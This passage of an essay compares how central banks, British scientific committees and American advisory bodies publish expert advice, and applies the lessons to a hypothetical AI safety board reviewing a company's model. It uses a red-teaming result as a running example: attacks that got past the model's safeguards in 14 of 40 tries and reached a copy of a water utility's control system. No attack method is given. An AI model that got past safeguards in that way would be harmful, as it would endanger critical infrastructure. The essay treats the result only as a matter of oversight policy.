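Leaving out names also prevents outsiders from checking whether a governor is already favouring their own country. Whether anonymity is still worthwhile depends on who would find out the votes anyway. A finance minister who dines with the governor may learn how they voted without a published record, in which case anonymity hides the vote only from the public. An AI adviser may likewise tell friends at an AI company what they advised. The European approach makes more sense for an international AI panel whose members come from rival governments than for a national board.

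### The argument nobody records

The obvious objection to Warsh's design is that it publishes what members say at the decision meeting but not the deliberation that shaped their views. Before the review, City AM's *Why you’ll never see the Bank of England’s meeting transcripts* complained that once the Bank had erased its recordings, the only record of how it made decisions was the memories of the people in the room. That is still largely true of the deliberation. If the nine members abandoned a good idea there because the Governor disapproved, the transcript of the decision meeting would not show that they had ever considered it.

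Warsh didn't think a recording would capture the real argument for long, because members would start having it somewhere else, as some Fed officials seem to have done. He proposed fuller minutes instead, which would set out the competing explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave each. He also proposed that the Bank eventually publish the staff papers, so that readers could see what members knew when they began.

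Both substitutes help, but the people under scrutiny have a good deal of control over them. Members agree the minutes line by line, which protects a dissenter from a careless summary but also lets the committee tidy up an embarrassing discussion. The Bank always publishes the main forecasts and briefing slides. Carney said members would have an incentive to add any other document that had influenced them, but they have much less incentive to add a memo that warned them against the decision they made.

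The split also makes its own effects hard to review. Warsh could defend the quality of the deliberation because he had listened to recordings of it, but a reviewer today would have none. If members had become timid in discussion since 2015, outsiders would have to learn this from the members themselves. Sealed recordings, open only to an independent reviewer every few years, would fix this, though members might not trust that they would stay sealed.

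Warsh's supporters included Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, a political scientist who studies central bank committees. LSE's *Warsh Review* praised his report as a robust defence of full and frank deliberation. Warsh had drawn heavily on her research, and disclosed that her husband was a deputy governor of the Bank. Her husband, Andrew Bailey, now chairs the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee. Readers may give her endorsement less weight because of these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

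Warsh has chaired the Federal Reserve since May 2026 and could try his design there. Ellen Meade, whose records of dissent researchers have used to study the Fed, discussed the possibility with Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. She thought he would need his colleagues' support and would have to consult Congress, since the change would remove a day of transcripts. She also wasn't sure the current system had a problem. Warsh has already separated some discussion from decisions, as one of the Fed's eight meetings in 2027 will be about strategy, with no vote on rates, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). If the Fed stopped recording such meetings, its system would be close to the British one.

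### A two-day meeting about one AI model

Warsh advised against copying his design for two of the Bank's other committees. One supervises individual banks and relies on their confidential data. The other looks for unlikely disasters in the financial system. If it does its job well, the disasters don't happen, and later readers can't easily tell whether its fears were justified. An AI safety board that assesses one company's model for rare but serious dangers would have both problems.

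The first problem is easier to solve for AI than for banking. News that a bank is weak can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. An AI board can publish much more once the developer has repaired the model. The second problem is harder, and a longer delay before publication only partly helps.

Suppose that a seven-member board meets on 2 and 3 March 2027 to discuss Larch's next model, which Larch plans to release on 7 April. An adapted version of the Bank's system might run as follows:

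- **2 March:** Members question the testers and argue about the result. Nobody records them, but a note-taker lists the main arguments without names.
- **3 March:** Each member reads out a written judgment, with the chair last, and votes. The board records this session and sends the minister the votes, the judgments and the test results that evening.
- **4 March:** The board announces that it has advised the minister on an unreleased model and will publish its advice by 2 June at the latest.
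- **7 April:** If Larch has repaired the weakness and releases the model, the board publishes its recommendation, the votes, each member's reasons by name, the success rate of 14 in 40 and a summary of the first day's arguments.
- **March 2029:** The board publishes the transcript of the second day and the testers' papers, without the wording of the attacks.

The June deadline is meant to stop Larch from keeping the advice secret by delaying the repair. If the weakness is still there on 2 June, or if Larch releases the model without fixing it, the board would publish its conclusion and the votes but withhold anything that would help an attacker.

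The lag of two years, instead of the Bank's eight, is a guess at how long a model takes to become widely used and then be replaced. Some members would still be on the board when the transcript came out, so they might be more guarded than their British counterparts, but a minister could consider their record before deciding whether to reappoint them.

If the model later caused serious harm, investigators could see how each member had voted and why, but they might not be able to find out whether a member had predicted that failure on 2 March and then let colleagues talk them out of it. The board could reduce this risk by letting any member add a named objection to the note-taker's list before the vote.

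## British scientific committees on mad cow disease, drugs and Covid-19

Britain's scientific committees resemble an AI safety board more closely than the Bank of England does, because they can only advise, while the Bank's rate-setters make their own decisions. Ministers can ignore the committees, quote them selectively or dismiss their members, and all of this happened between 1989 and 2020, over mad cow disease, illegal drugs and Covid-19. Some of the damage came from mistaken advice, and some from sound advice that ministers used badly. Publishing the advice could have repaired only part of that damage, though people often blame secrecy for it.

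### Beef and the campaign of reassurance

Mad cow disease, or BSE, destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers used feed that contained protein from other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. The best clue was scrapie, a similar disease that had been common in sheep for two centuries without any apparent harm to people, which suggested that beef was safe if BSE behaved the same way.

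In February 1989 a small group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people from mad cow disease was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. The government published their report, and for years afterwards ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

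By then a new expert group, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), was advising ministers in private. During the crisis, a reader complained in The Independent's *BSE reveals systemic failure of government* that SEAC did not have to publish its advice and that the public had no right to see its agendas, research papers or minutes. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness.

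The next government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. By the time the inquiry reported in October 2000, more than 80 people had died or seemed to be dying, most of them young. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry still judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed in 1996 and stopped believing what the government told them about risk.

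According to the BSE Inquiry, the government did not hide the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but it failed to tell people that this evidence had changed the perceived chance of human infection. For example, newspapers reported in 1990 that a cat had died of a similar disease, which meant that BSE could probably jump between species. A reader could know this without knowing how much the cat's death worried the experts. In the Larch case, the equivalent would be to publish that 14 of 40 attacks succeeded without adding that the testers now thought real water companies were in danger.

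Beef was supposed to be safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the parts most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord. Some official statements also left out this condition, and gave the impression that BSE could not infect people at all. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors heard the same message. Phillips found that nobody had told the people enforcing the precautions about the possible risk to humans, and that the widespread belief that there was no threat made enforcement less rigorous. When government vets made unannounced visits in 1995, they found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

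This is the best evidence from BSE that withholding a judgment can physically harm people. Nobody can say how many infections withholding it caused, since many people had probably eaten infected beef before the precautions existed. But a worker who thinks a rule is pointless will follow it less carefully, and the engineer at the water company would be in the same position if the institute told her to disconnect a system without explaining why.

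Southwood's group relied on the comparison with scrapie because it was the best evidence they had, and they said so in a public document, so secrecy doesn't explain the original mistake. Ministers also ignored the group's warning even though it was published. The public mainly lacked an up-to-date account of what the advisers believed after 1989. If SEAC had published one every few months, ministers would have found it harder, though probably not impossible, to keep saying without qualification that beef was safe.

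Officials had some reason to fear an over-reaction. Beef sales collapsed after the announcement in March 1996, and the European Union didn't fully lift its ban on British beef for ten years. But people were reacting to several deaths and years of false reassurance, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how they would have responded to a cautious warning in 1990. Phillips concluded that governments should publish their committees' advice and reasoning, admit uncertainty, and trust the public to respond rationally.

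SEAC member John Collinge wanted the committee to meet in public so that people could see how unsettled the science was, but other members feared that the media would misrepresent them, according to FWi's *BSE advisors may end debate secrecy* (2000). Nature's *British BSE committee opens up to the public* (2001) describes a plan to open some sessions and close those that involved commercial secrets or patients' details.

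Habits took longer to change. In 2001, a member of Phillips's panel warned in The Independent's *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'* that the "same old gang" seemed to be in charge of the new department for food and farming. The Food Standards Agency, which the government created partly to restore trust, was committed to openness from the start, but the academic paper *BSE in the UK* found its advice on possible BSE in sheep less than fully transparent. The paper said advisers must state the assumptions behind their advice, including their value judgments, and show how they reasoned from them, which a committee can fail to do even if it publishes every document it has.

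### The sacking of David Nutt

The argument over illegal drugs began with advice that was already public. Ministers must by law consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of experts, before they change a drug's legal class, which ranges from A (the heaviest penalties) to C (the lightest). In 2008 the council recommended that cannabis stay in class C. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B anyway, telling Parliament she was worried about stronger varieties and uncertain long-term harm to mental health. A few months later the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A to class B, and the government refused.

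Until then, the system had worked largely as supporters of publication would want. Everyone could read the advice, and a minister who rejected it had to say why. The trouble started when the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, kept arguing after the decision.

Smith had already reprimanded Nutt for suggesting that taking ecstasy was no riskier than frequent horse riding. In a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, he described the danger of psychotic illness from cannabis as "relatively small" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also ranked ecstasy, LSD and cannabis as less harmful than alcohol and tobacco. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited him, published an edited version of the lecture on 29 October (Garside, *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). The next day Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign.

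Nutt faced no consequences for three months after the lecture, so the publicity probably mattered more to the government than the content. Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", according to a newspaper report that the Media Awareness Project reposted as *Home Secretary Sacks Chief Adviser for Saying Many Drugs Are Safer Than*. He also accused Nutt of going beyond his role and lobbying for a change of policy (MercoPress, *British government sacks chief drugs’ advisor*, 2009). Nutt replied that the government was misleading the public about drugs (Laurance, *Sacked*, 2009).

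Johnson had a point about confusion, because listeners can't easily tell whether the chair of an official council is giving the council's advice or a personal opinion. The council's spokesman said that Nutt had spoken as an academic, but few newspaper readers would have noticed. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) argued that Nutt knew what he had signed up to when he became chair, and saw no reason why the dismissal should put other scientists off.

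Other scientists disagreed. Les King, a chemist, and Marion Walker, a pharmacist, resigned from the council within days. The Media Awareness Project's *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking*, another reposted newspaper report, described fears that experts would become reluctant to sit on such bodies. The remaining 28 members met on 10 November to decide what to do, and the government ordered a review of the council's future (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). Three more members left after that meeting. It is much harder to know how many outside experts later turned down a government invitation because of the affair, since people who decline don't usually announce it.

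The dismissal also did not quieten Nutt. In January 2010 he launched an independent committee on drugs with several former council members and led it as a rival to the government's council. That November he and two colleagues published a ranking in The Lancet that put alcohol first for overall harm.

Nutt's story is weak evidence that AI safety advisers would lose their jobs for publishing unwelcome advice. The government had let the council publish unwelcome advice on both cannabis and ecstasy without sacking anyone, and Nutt lost his position for disputing the policy afterwards. The head of a safety institute who published the Larch result would be doing what the council did. If the minister let the release go ahead and the head then gave a lecture calling the decision indefensible, the head would be acting much more like Nutt.

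Better publication of advice also cannot settle disputes like the one between Nutt and Johnson, because a drug's legal class partly expresses disapproval. A minister could accept all of Nutt's figures and still put cannabis in class B to discourage people from trying it. Johnson might have avoided the dispute by saying openly that the decision rested on more than the science.

### Freedom to speak and "mutual trust"

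After Nutt's dismissal, leading scientists, including Royal Society president Lord Rees, pressed the government for written rules. The Commons science committee asked Johnson, Nutt and two chief scientific advisers for their accounts and published Johnson's, according to the UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009). The government issued its rules on 24 March 2010 as the Government Office for Science's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010).

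The *Principles of scientific advice to government* allow advisers to tell the public what they have advised, even when it appears to contradict government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Advisers may also talk to the media independently, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. But the principles also include the condition that neither the government nor its advisers should "act to undermine mutual trust".

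That phrase divided scientists. An earlier draft went further, asking the two sides to "work together to reach a shared position", which would have made it difficult for an adviser to disagree at all. The government dropped this wording but kept the clause on trust, as Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010) reported. The worry is that a minister embarrassed by an adviser can truthfully say that trust has gone, whoever is to blame.

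The science minister, Lord Drayson, told MPs that the government would have to identify a clear example of a breach before dismissing anyone (Times Higher Education's *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*). This assurance was helpful, but Drayson would be out of office within weeks. Polly Taylor, a vet on the drugs council, resigned over the principles a few days after they came out. Evan Harris, an MP who had helped to write them, was still unhappy with the final version more than a year later, according to Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011).

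In the UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), the science committee called for the principles to be given more force by adding them to the Ministerial Code, the rules that prime ministers set for their ministers. The version issued after the May 2010 election included an instruction to have regard to the principles. An adviser who thinks a minister has broken them can therefore complain to the prime minister, who may well have approved what the minister did.

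### SAGE behind closed doors

Ten years later the government relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, whose members it would not name. SAGE has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser assembles it when a crisis begins and invites whichever experts are needed. It first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, chaired the meeting with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

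In early April Vallance wrote to MPs that the names of SAGE's members were secret because the government's security advisers had recommended it, to keep members safe and protect them from lobbying. The government planned to release the names and minutes once SAGE had stopped meeting about the emergency. That delay had been tolerable for a flood or a volcanic ash cloud, which lasts for days or weeks. But nobody knew when the pandemic would end, and ministers were telling people to stay at home based on advice the public could not read.

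The government released a first batch of scientific papers on 20 March, but no minutes. On 24 April The Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. Downing Street said he had listened and occasionally asked questions. That may have been true, but the public could not check it without the minutes.

On 4 May the government published a list of participants, leaving out a couple of people who had not agreed to be named. The same day David King, a former chief scientific adviser, held the first meeting of a rival group, Independent SAGE, and broadcast it on YouTube. Its members argued in public and regularly briefed journalists. Critics complained that the name confused people and that the group campaigned for particular policies, which the official SAGE avoided. King's group had no access to unpublished government data, so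 it could show how scientists reason but could not fully check the government's advice. The group did increase the pressure on ministers to publish.

The official minutes appeared on 29 May, more than four months after the first meeting and 67 days after the meeting on 23 March, the day Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown.

### Could outsiders have caught the mistake?

Earlier publication might have helped correct an error from March 2020. On 16 March SAGE recorded that cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. In two weeks, an epidemic grows about sixfold if it doubles every five and a half days, but sixteenfold if it doubles every three and a half. A minister who believed the 16 March figure would have thought there was much more time to act.

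If SAGE had published the first estimate at once, many mathematicians and epidemiologists outside government could have compared it with hospital admissions, and one of them might have raised the alarm a few days sooner. The epidemic was growing so fast that a few days mattered. The second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, published in November 2025, cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total.

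But publishing the advice would not necessarily have saved all of those lives. Britain was testing few people, so everyone had poor data, and some of the government's own modellers were reaching the higher growth rate at about the same time. Ministers might have hesitated even with the right figure. The inquiry described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late", and traced much of the delay to February, when ministers had enough warning to prepare but did too little. Publication might have corrected a mistaken estimate a little earlier, but it would have done less to help a government that was slow to act on the warnings it already had.

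That autumn is a better guide to how publication affects ministers, because by then SAGE was publishing regularly. On 21 September 2020 it gave ministers a list of five measures to consider introducing immediately, beginning with a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker". Ministers adopted only one, advice to work from home. The minutes came out on the evening of 12 October, shortly after Johnson announced a milder system of local restrictions. The next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker and cited SAGE. Johnson resisted until the end of the month, and a second lockdown began in England on 5 November.

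Publication partly did what its supporters promise. People could see that the government had rejected its scientists' main suggestion, and Johnson had to defend the choice. He had a defence, since closing businesses also does harm. It is unclear whether publication changed the decision, because hospital admissions were rising fast and would have put pressure on him anyway. The delay also weakened its effect, since SAGE had suggested immediate action but the public argument about it started three weeks later. If the minutes had come out on 22 September, Johnson would have had to justify himself before he chose the milder system.

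### What the Covid-19 Inquiry heard about advice

The inquiry found groupthink, but mostly in the years before the pandemic. In its first report, in July 2024, it said the UK had planned for the wrong pandemic, flu. It found that ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion, and that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views and faced too little outside challenge. Secrecy was only part of the reason, because the government's main flu pandemic strategy had been on its website since 2011. Outsiders could have asked why it covered other viruses so little, but few people read such plans before a pandemic. The inquiry therefore recommended "red teams", outsiders whose job is to attack a plan. It also wanted governments to publish the lessons of emergency exercises within three months.

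An AI safety board that published every assessment could still have the same problem. If its members all came from the same few companies and shared the same assumptions, publication would help only if someone with different assumptions read the assessments and objected. Paying a few people to do this would be more reliable than hoping for volunteers.

Ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". Whitty told the inquiry that he at first welcomed the phrase as a sign that ministers took science seriously, but soon came to see it as a millstone round the scientists' necks. SAGE could estimate how many people might die under different restrictions, but it couldn't say how many lost jobs or missed school days a saved life was worth. The phrase made it seem that the scientists had answered that question too. Published advice makes such a claim easier to challenge, because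 readers can see that SAGE offered options and estimates and left the choice to ministers.

Johnson seldom read SAGE's minutes. He told the inquiry that he had relied on Vallance's and Whitty's summaries, and that in retrospect it might have been valuable to hear SAGE's discussions "unpasteurised". A prime minister has to rely on summaries, but they leave out information, and the public could eventually read more of SAGE's reasoning than Johnson usually did.

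Vallance told the inquiry that everyone could see the scientific advice but not the economic advice, and that it wasn't obvious what the economic advice was based on. Newspaper readers in October 2020 could therefore study the case for a circuit breaker in detail, but not the Treasury's analysis of what one would cost. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this made the government look more reckless than it was or protected a weak economic argument from criticism. Two months earlier, the Treasury had subsidised restaurant meals through its Eat Out to Help Out scheme, and Vallance and Whitty both said that nobody had consulted them beforehand.

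The same imbalance could easily arise with AI. If a government published its safety institute's warning about Larch but kept private the business department's estimate of what a delay would cost, people would hear only one side of the decision. In its second report, the inquiry recommended that in a national emergency governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, along with the minutes of expert groups. It allowed exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal privacy and commercial confidentiality.

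### Abuse of named scientists

Vallance's early worry about members' safety proved reasonable. In June 2021 two men accosted Whitty in a London park, and one of them put him in a headlock while filming. Jonathan Van-Tam, then Whitty's deputy, told the inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats and that the police had suggested the family leave home for a while. *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists in several countries who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. Scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

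The published minutes probably contributed little to the abuse of scientists. Whitty and Van-Tam were famous because they stood beside the Prime Minister at televised briefings, and the scientists in Nature's survey had all appeared in the media. SAGE's minutes list who attended but don't attribute views, so an angry reader couldn't learn which member had argued for closing pubs. Publishing members' names did make the less famous ones easier to find. It also let people look up their jobs and interests, which they couldn't do in March 2020.

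There is some case for preferring SAGE's compromise to the Bank of England's newer practice of publishing each member's reasons by name. Interest rate decisions have rarely led anyone to threaten an economist's children. If an AI system caused a disaster, or if advisers persuaded a government to ban a product that millions of people used every day, the advisers might be treated more like Whitty. A government that wants named judgments from them should be ready to pay for their security. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that members of scientific groups, who often served unpaid, be given standard terms of appointment that include payment for their time, access to support and help with personal safety.

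### The present code for scientific committees

Britain now has fairly detailed guidance on most of these matters. The government first issued a code for its scientific committees in 2001, the year after Phillips reported, and revised it in 2011 because of the Nutt affair. The current version, the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), was last updated in March 2024. The *Review of the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* reports that the government's consultation on the text drew only 15 responses, which concentrated on independence, transparency and diversity.

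A committee should normally publish its advice when it gives it to the government, or as soon as it reasonably can afterwards. If it has a good reason to give advice privately, it should consider publishing that advice as soon as the reason no longer applies. It should also set a realistic deadline for any delayed release. SAGE's three-week delay in autumn 2020 would be hard to defend under this rule.

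Committees should publish minutes that a member of the public can follow, generally without saying who said what. They can put sensitive material in an undisclosed annex. They usually approve the minutes at their next meeting and publish them soon after, but committees that meet rarely should have a way to agree and publish minutes within three months. Ministers may attend as observers, and the minutes should then detail their contributions. The rule on ministers doesn't mention political advisers such as Dominic Cummings.

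A committee should aim for agreement, but not by hiding real differences. Where members can't agree, the record should set out the majority and minority positions and the reasons for each. It need not name the people on either side unless they ask. Once the committee has settled its position, members should support it and avoid undermining the committee's authority. Nutt could have accepted that last rule, since he was defending his council's advice against a minister.

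The code also says that a department should not make announcements on subjects related to a committee's advice without clearance from its chair and members. With such a rule in 1990, SEAC could have refused to clear a statement that beef was safe unless it mentioned the precautions against BSE. However, committees publish their final advice only where the chair and members think it appropriate. They should record their reasons for withholding it, but those reasons may also go unpublished.

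Under the code, an expert committee could give private advice on the Larch warning and publish it after the repair, much as the board modelled on the Bank of England would. The main difference is that the committee would publish the two doubters' reasons but let them choose whether to be named.

The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* is guidance, not law, so no committee has to do any of this. The government does expect committees to apply it where possible. If a committee can't follow part of it, for instance because of security concerns, its secretariat should record why. Security concerns could justify exceptions for much of the work on advanced AI.

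The code is meant for any committee or council that assesses or advises on data from a scientific field, and it explicitly includes technology and engineering. It would therefore cover a board of outside experts that advised a British department on AI models, whatever the board's formal status. The AI Security Institute fits less well, because it is a government organisation with its own staff, not a committee of appointed experts. It met the code's standard on timing when it published its November letter within a day, but only because Burnham wanted the letter out. The code does not cover personal advisers such as Jade Leung and Matt Clifford, because it was written for committees. The 2010 principles may cover some individual advisers, since they apply to people who give the government independent scientific or engineering advice, but a civil servant on a minister's staff would struggle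 to claim that independence.

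## American open-meeting law, reactor safety and the AI commission

British committees can depart from their code on openness because it is only guidance. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has made openness a legal duty since 1972. A committee of outside experts must normally announce its meetings, let the public watch and make its papers available, and a court can order it to do so. But the Act applies only to committees, and much American advice on AI safety comes from people it doesn't cover.

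### How the Act works

By 1970 advisory committees had multiplied and followed no consistent rules. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for members of Congress, reports that senators feared unmonitored committees could influence officials against the public interest (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

The Act applies when the President or an agency sets up, or manages and controls, a group to get advice, and at least one member is not a permanent federal employee. It does not cover a gathering of people who each give their own advice without trying to reach a common position.

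Before its first meeting, a committee files a charter that sets out its task. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. Some members serve as independent experts, who must disclose their finances and deal with any conflicts of interest. Others represent an industry, a trade union or a campaign, and agencies don't review them for conflicts because everyone expects them to take a side. The head of an AI company could therefore properly sit on a committee as an industry representative, as long as the agency balanced that view with others.

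The agency must announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of official notices, with a summary of the agenda. Anyone may attend and submit a written statement, though the agency decides whether visitors can speak. The minutes must list who was there, describe each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it, and include copies of the documents it received or approved. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days. The public can also inspect the committee's working papers and drafts, unless they are exempt under freedom of information law.

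A committee can close all or part of a meeting on any of ten grounds in another openness law, the Government in the Sunshine Act. They include protecting trade secrets and personal privacy. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, closes meetings where scientists assess grant applications, because the applications describe ideas that someone might patent. Closures are common, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS*, which reports 7,173 meetings by 825 committees in fiscal year 2014.

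The Act lets outsiders compare a committee's advice with what officials decide, but officials are free to ignore the advice and usually needn't explain why. The only exception is that when a presidential committee issues a public report, the President must tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing.

Suppose an American agency learned five weeks before release that Larch's model had broken into the copy of the water company's control system. If seven of the agency's own staff discussed the result, the Act would not apply. If the agency took the result to a standing committee of outside experts, it would have to give 15 days' notice of the meeting, which would leave the committee less than three weeks to influence the release. The committee could close to the public the session on how the testers got past the safeguards. The certified minutes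 might not appear until about ten weeks after Larch released the model. The government can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances if it publishes its reasons beforehand. Even so, the timetable suits a committee that advises on standards better than one that has to give an urgent warning.

Committees can also do much of their work in private without breaking the Act. Members can meet without notice to do research or draft position papers, and a subcommittee is exempt if it reports to its parent committee rather than directly to an official. A few members could therefore settle their differences in a subcommittee and bring an agreed text to the public meeting, much as some Federal Reserve officials seem to have done on Mondays. In 2011 an official body that studies government procedure suggested web forums where the public could follow members' written exchanges between meetings, but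 the agency that administers the Act had not adopted the idea by 2024. Government auditors found in 2020 that some committees were not keeping proper minutes.

### How the reactor committee gives advice

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) shows that experts can give detailed technical advice under these rules. Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 to advise on reactor hazards and safety standards. Its members are outside specialists who advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether a company may build or run a reactor.

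The committee meets for two days in most months. It sends its conclusions to the NRC's chairman in public letters, and members who disagree can attach comments under their own names. The NRC publishes transcripts of the meetings, and the committee publishes its certified minutes as a letter to the chairman, as it did for its April meeting (ACRS, 2026). It closes sessions when a company has to reveal proprietary design details or members need to discuss how to protect a plant from attack.

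The reactor committee's leaders also face questions in public from the people they advise. The NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), a transcript from June, names all five commissioners and three of the committee's members. The Bank of England would wait eight years to publish such a record. An interest-rate committee has more reason to wait, since investors trade on signs of disagreement, but an AI adviser who says frank technical discussion is impossible in public would have to explain how the reactor committee manages it. The committee's members may still be less frank than they would be in private. Economists have made that comparison for the Fed, but nobody has made it for the reactor committee.

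Outsiders could follow the effects of the committee's advice on a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the nuclear reaction. In early 2020 members worried that, after certain accidents, water with too little boron might flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design. In its letter of 29 July 2020, the committee supported the design overall but listed matters that still needed work, including whether tubes in the steam generators could withstand unstable flows of water and steam.

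NRC staff completed their safety evaluation the following month. When the NRC certified the design in January 2023, it left the steam generator question out of the approval, so any company that wants to build the reactor has to answer it first. The committee was not solely responsible for this, because the NRC's own staff had also treated the question as unfinished. Still, an outsider can read the warning, see that the regulator neither ignored it nor rejected the whole design because of it, and find out what remains to be done. For the Larch model, the equivalent would be a public record showing that the institute had found a weakness in the safeguards, what Larch had changed, and which tests it still had to pass.

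NuScale had little choice about showing its design to the reactor committee, because it needed the NRC's approval, whereas an American AI company can refuse to share its model. The committee is therefore good evidence that experts can work publicly while handling a company's secrets, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI companies would keep cooperating voluntarily.

### Cutting the committee to its legal minimum

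In an executive order of 23 May 2025, the White House (2025) told the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required. The committee's reviews of permits and licences were to focus on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* web page paraphrases this as "unique, novel and noteworthy", which, read literally, is a stricter test.

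Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that weakening the committee was counterintuitive. It had just added members with the expertise to assess new kinds of reactor, and the order would make it cut people as applications for those reactors arrived.

The White House could shrink the committee but not abolish it, because Congress had written its main duties into law. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to put the order into effect. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in the announcement, calling it "reflective of our mission" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). He may not have been free to object. By then, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026), Trump had fired one of the NRC's commissioners, replaced its chair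 and required the White House to review all its draft rules.

Gayed (2026) reports in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter for investors, that the rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless serious objections arrive by 17 December. The rule ends the committee's automatic review of applications to keep existing reactors running, of which the NRC expects 85. It also stops the committee from starting general safety studies without the NRC's approval. Gayed welcomes these changes, arguing that the committee had become a second regulator that rechecked finished work and added months to each application.

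He reports that dropping the committee from a licence renewal saves 87.5 hours of review, about two weeks of one person's time, and $23,000 in travel. That seems a modest amount for a second opinion on running an old reactor for another 20 years. If the committee really does add months of delay, that is the better argument for dropping it, since a delay can cost a company far more than the review.

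Losing the power to start studies may matter more than losing the renewals. An adviser who can only answer questions will miss dangers that officials haven't thought to ask about or don't want to ask about. The European Union's Scientific Panel on AI can issue warnings without being asked, though perhaps only in private. The reactor committee's letters will all still be public, but the committee will have less say over what they are about.

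The Office of Rep. Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* backs a bill to narrow the committee's legal duties. It argues that the committee was essential in 1957, when reactors were largely untested and the government had few experts of its own, but that the NRC has since built up plenty. The historical point is fair. By that reasoning, AI is where nuclear power was in 1957, because the technology is new and the American centre that tests it is small. People could consistently want fewer outside reviews of reactors and more of AI.

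The committee also does some important work in private. In July 2025 the NRC revised the procedures for the committee's subcommittees (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS); ACRS Procedures for Meetings*, 2025). A year later the committee advised on a sweeping revision of the rules for licensing reactors and choosing their sites. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) acknowledged "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements" with NRC staff over the previous six months. The full committee discussed the revision for at most two days at its July meeting.

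This may be reasonable, since the NRC was still drafting the rules and officials can test rough ideas more easily in private. But if a member raised a serious objection in March and withdrew it in May, a reader of the July letter would probably never know. In September, senators sent the NRC a letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) asking how it had developed 27 sets of new rules and what part the reactor committee had played. They can learn from public letters what the committee concluded, but not how early anyone consulted it or whether its advice changed a draft.

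### EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI

American law on open advice has also been tested on an AI advisory body. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the country should develop AI for defence and national security. It had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, who had once run Google. For more than a year it met in private, published no agendas or minutes, and received more than 100 briefings from government agencies and members of Congress. Lawfare quoted a commentator's complaint that outsiders knew little more than that the members had met.

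In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the commission's papers and for access to its meetings. It got no real answer and sued two weeks later. The government argued that freedom of information law didn't apply because the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December, because Congress had set up the commission as an establishment in the executive branch, and the law's definition of an agency includes such establishments. EPIC celebrated the ruling in *VICTORY* (2019).

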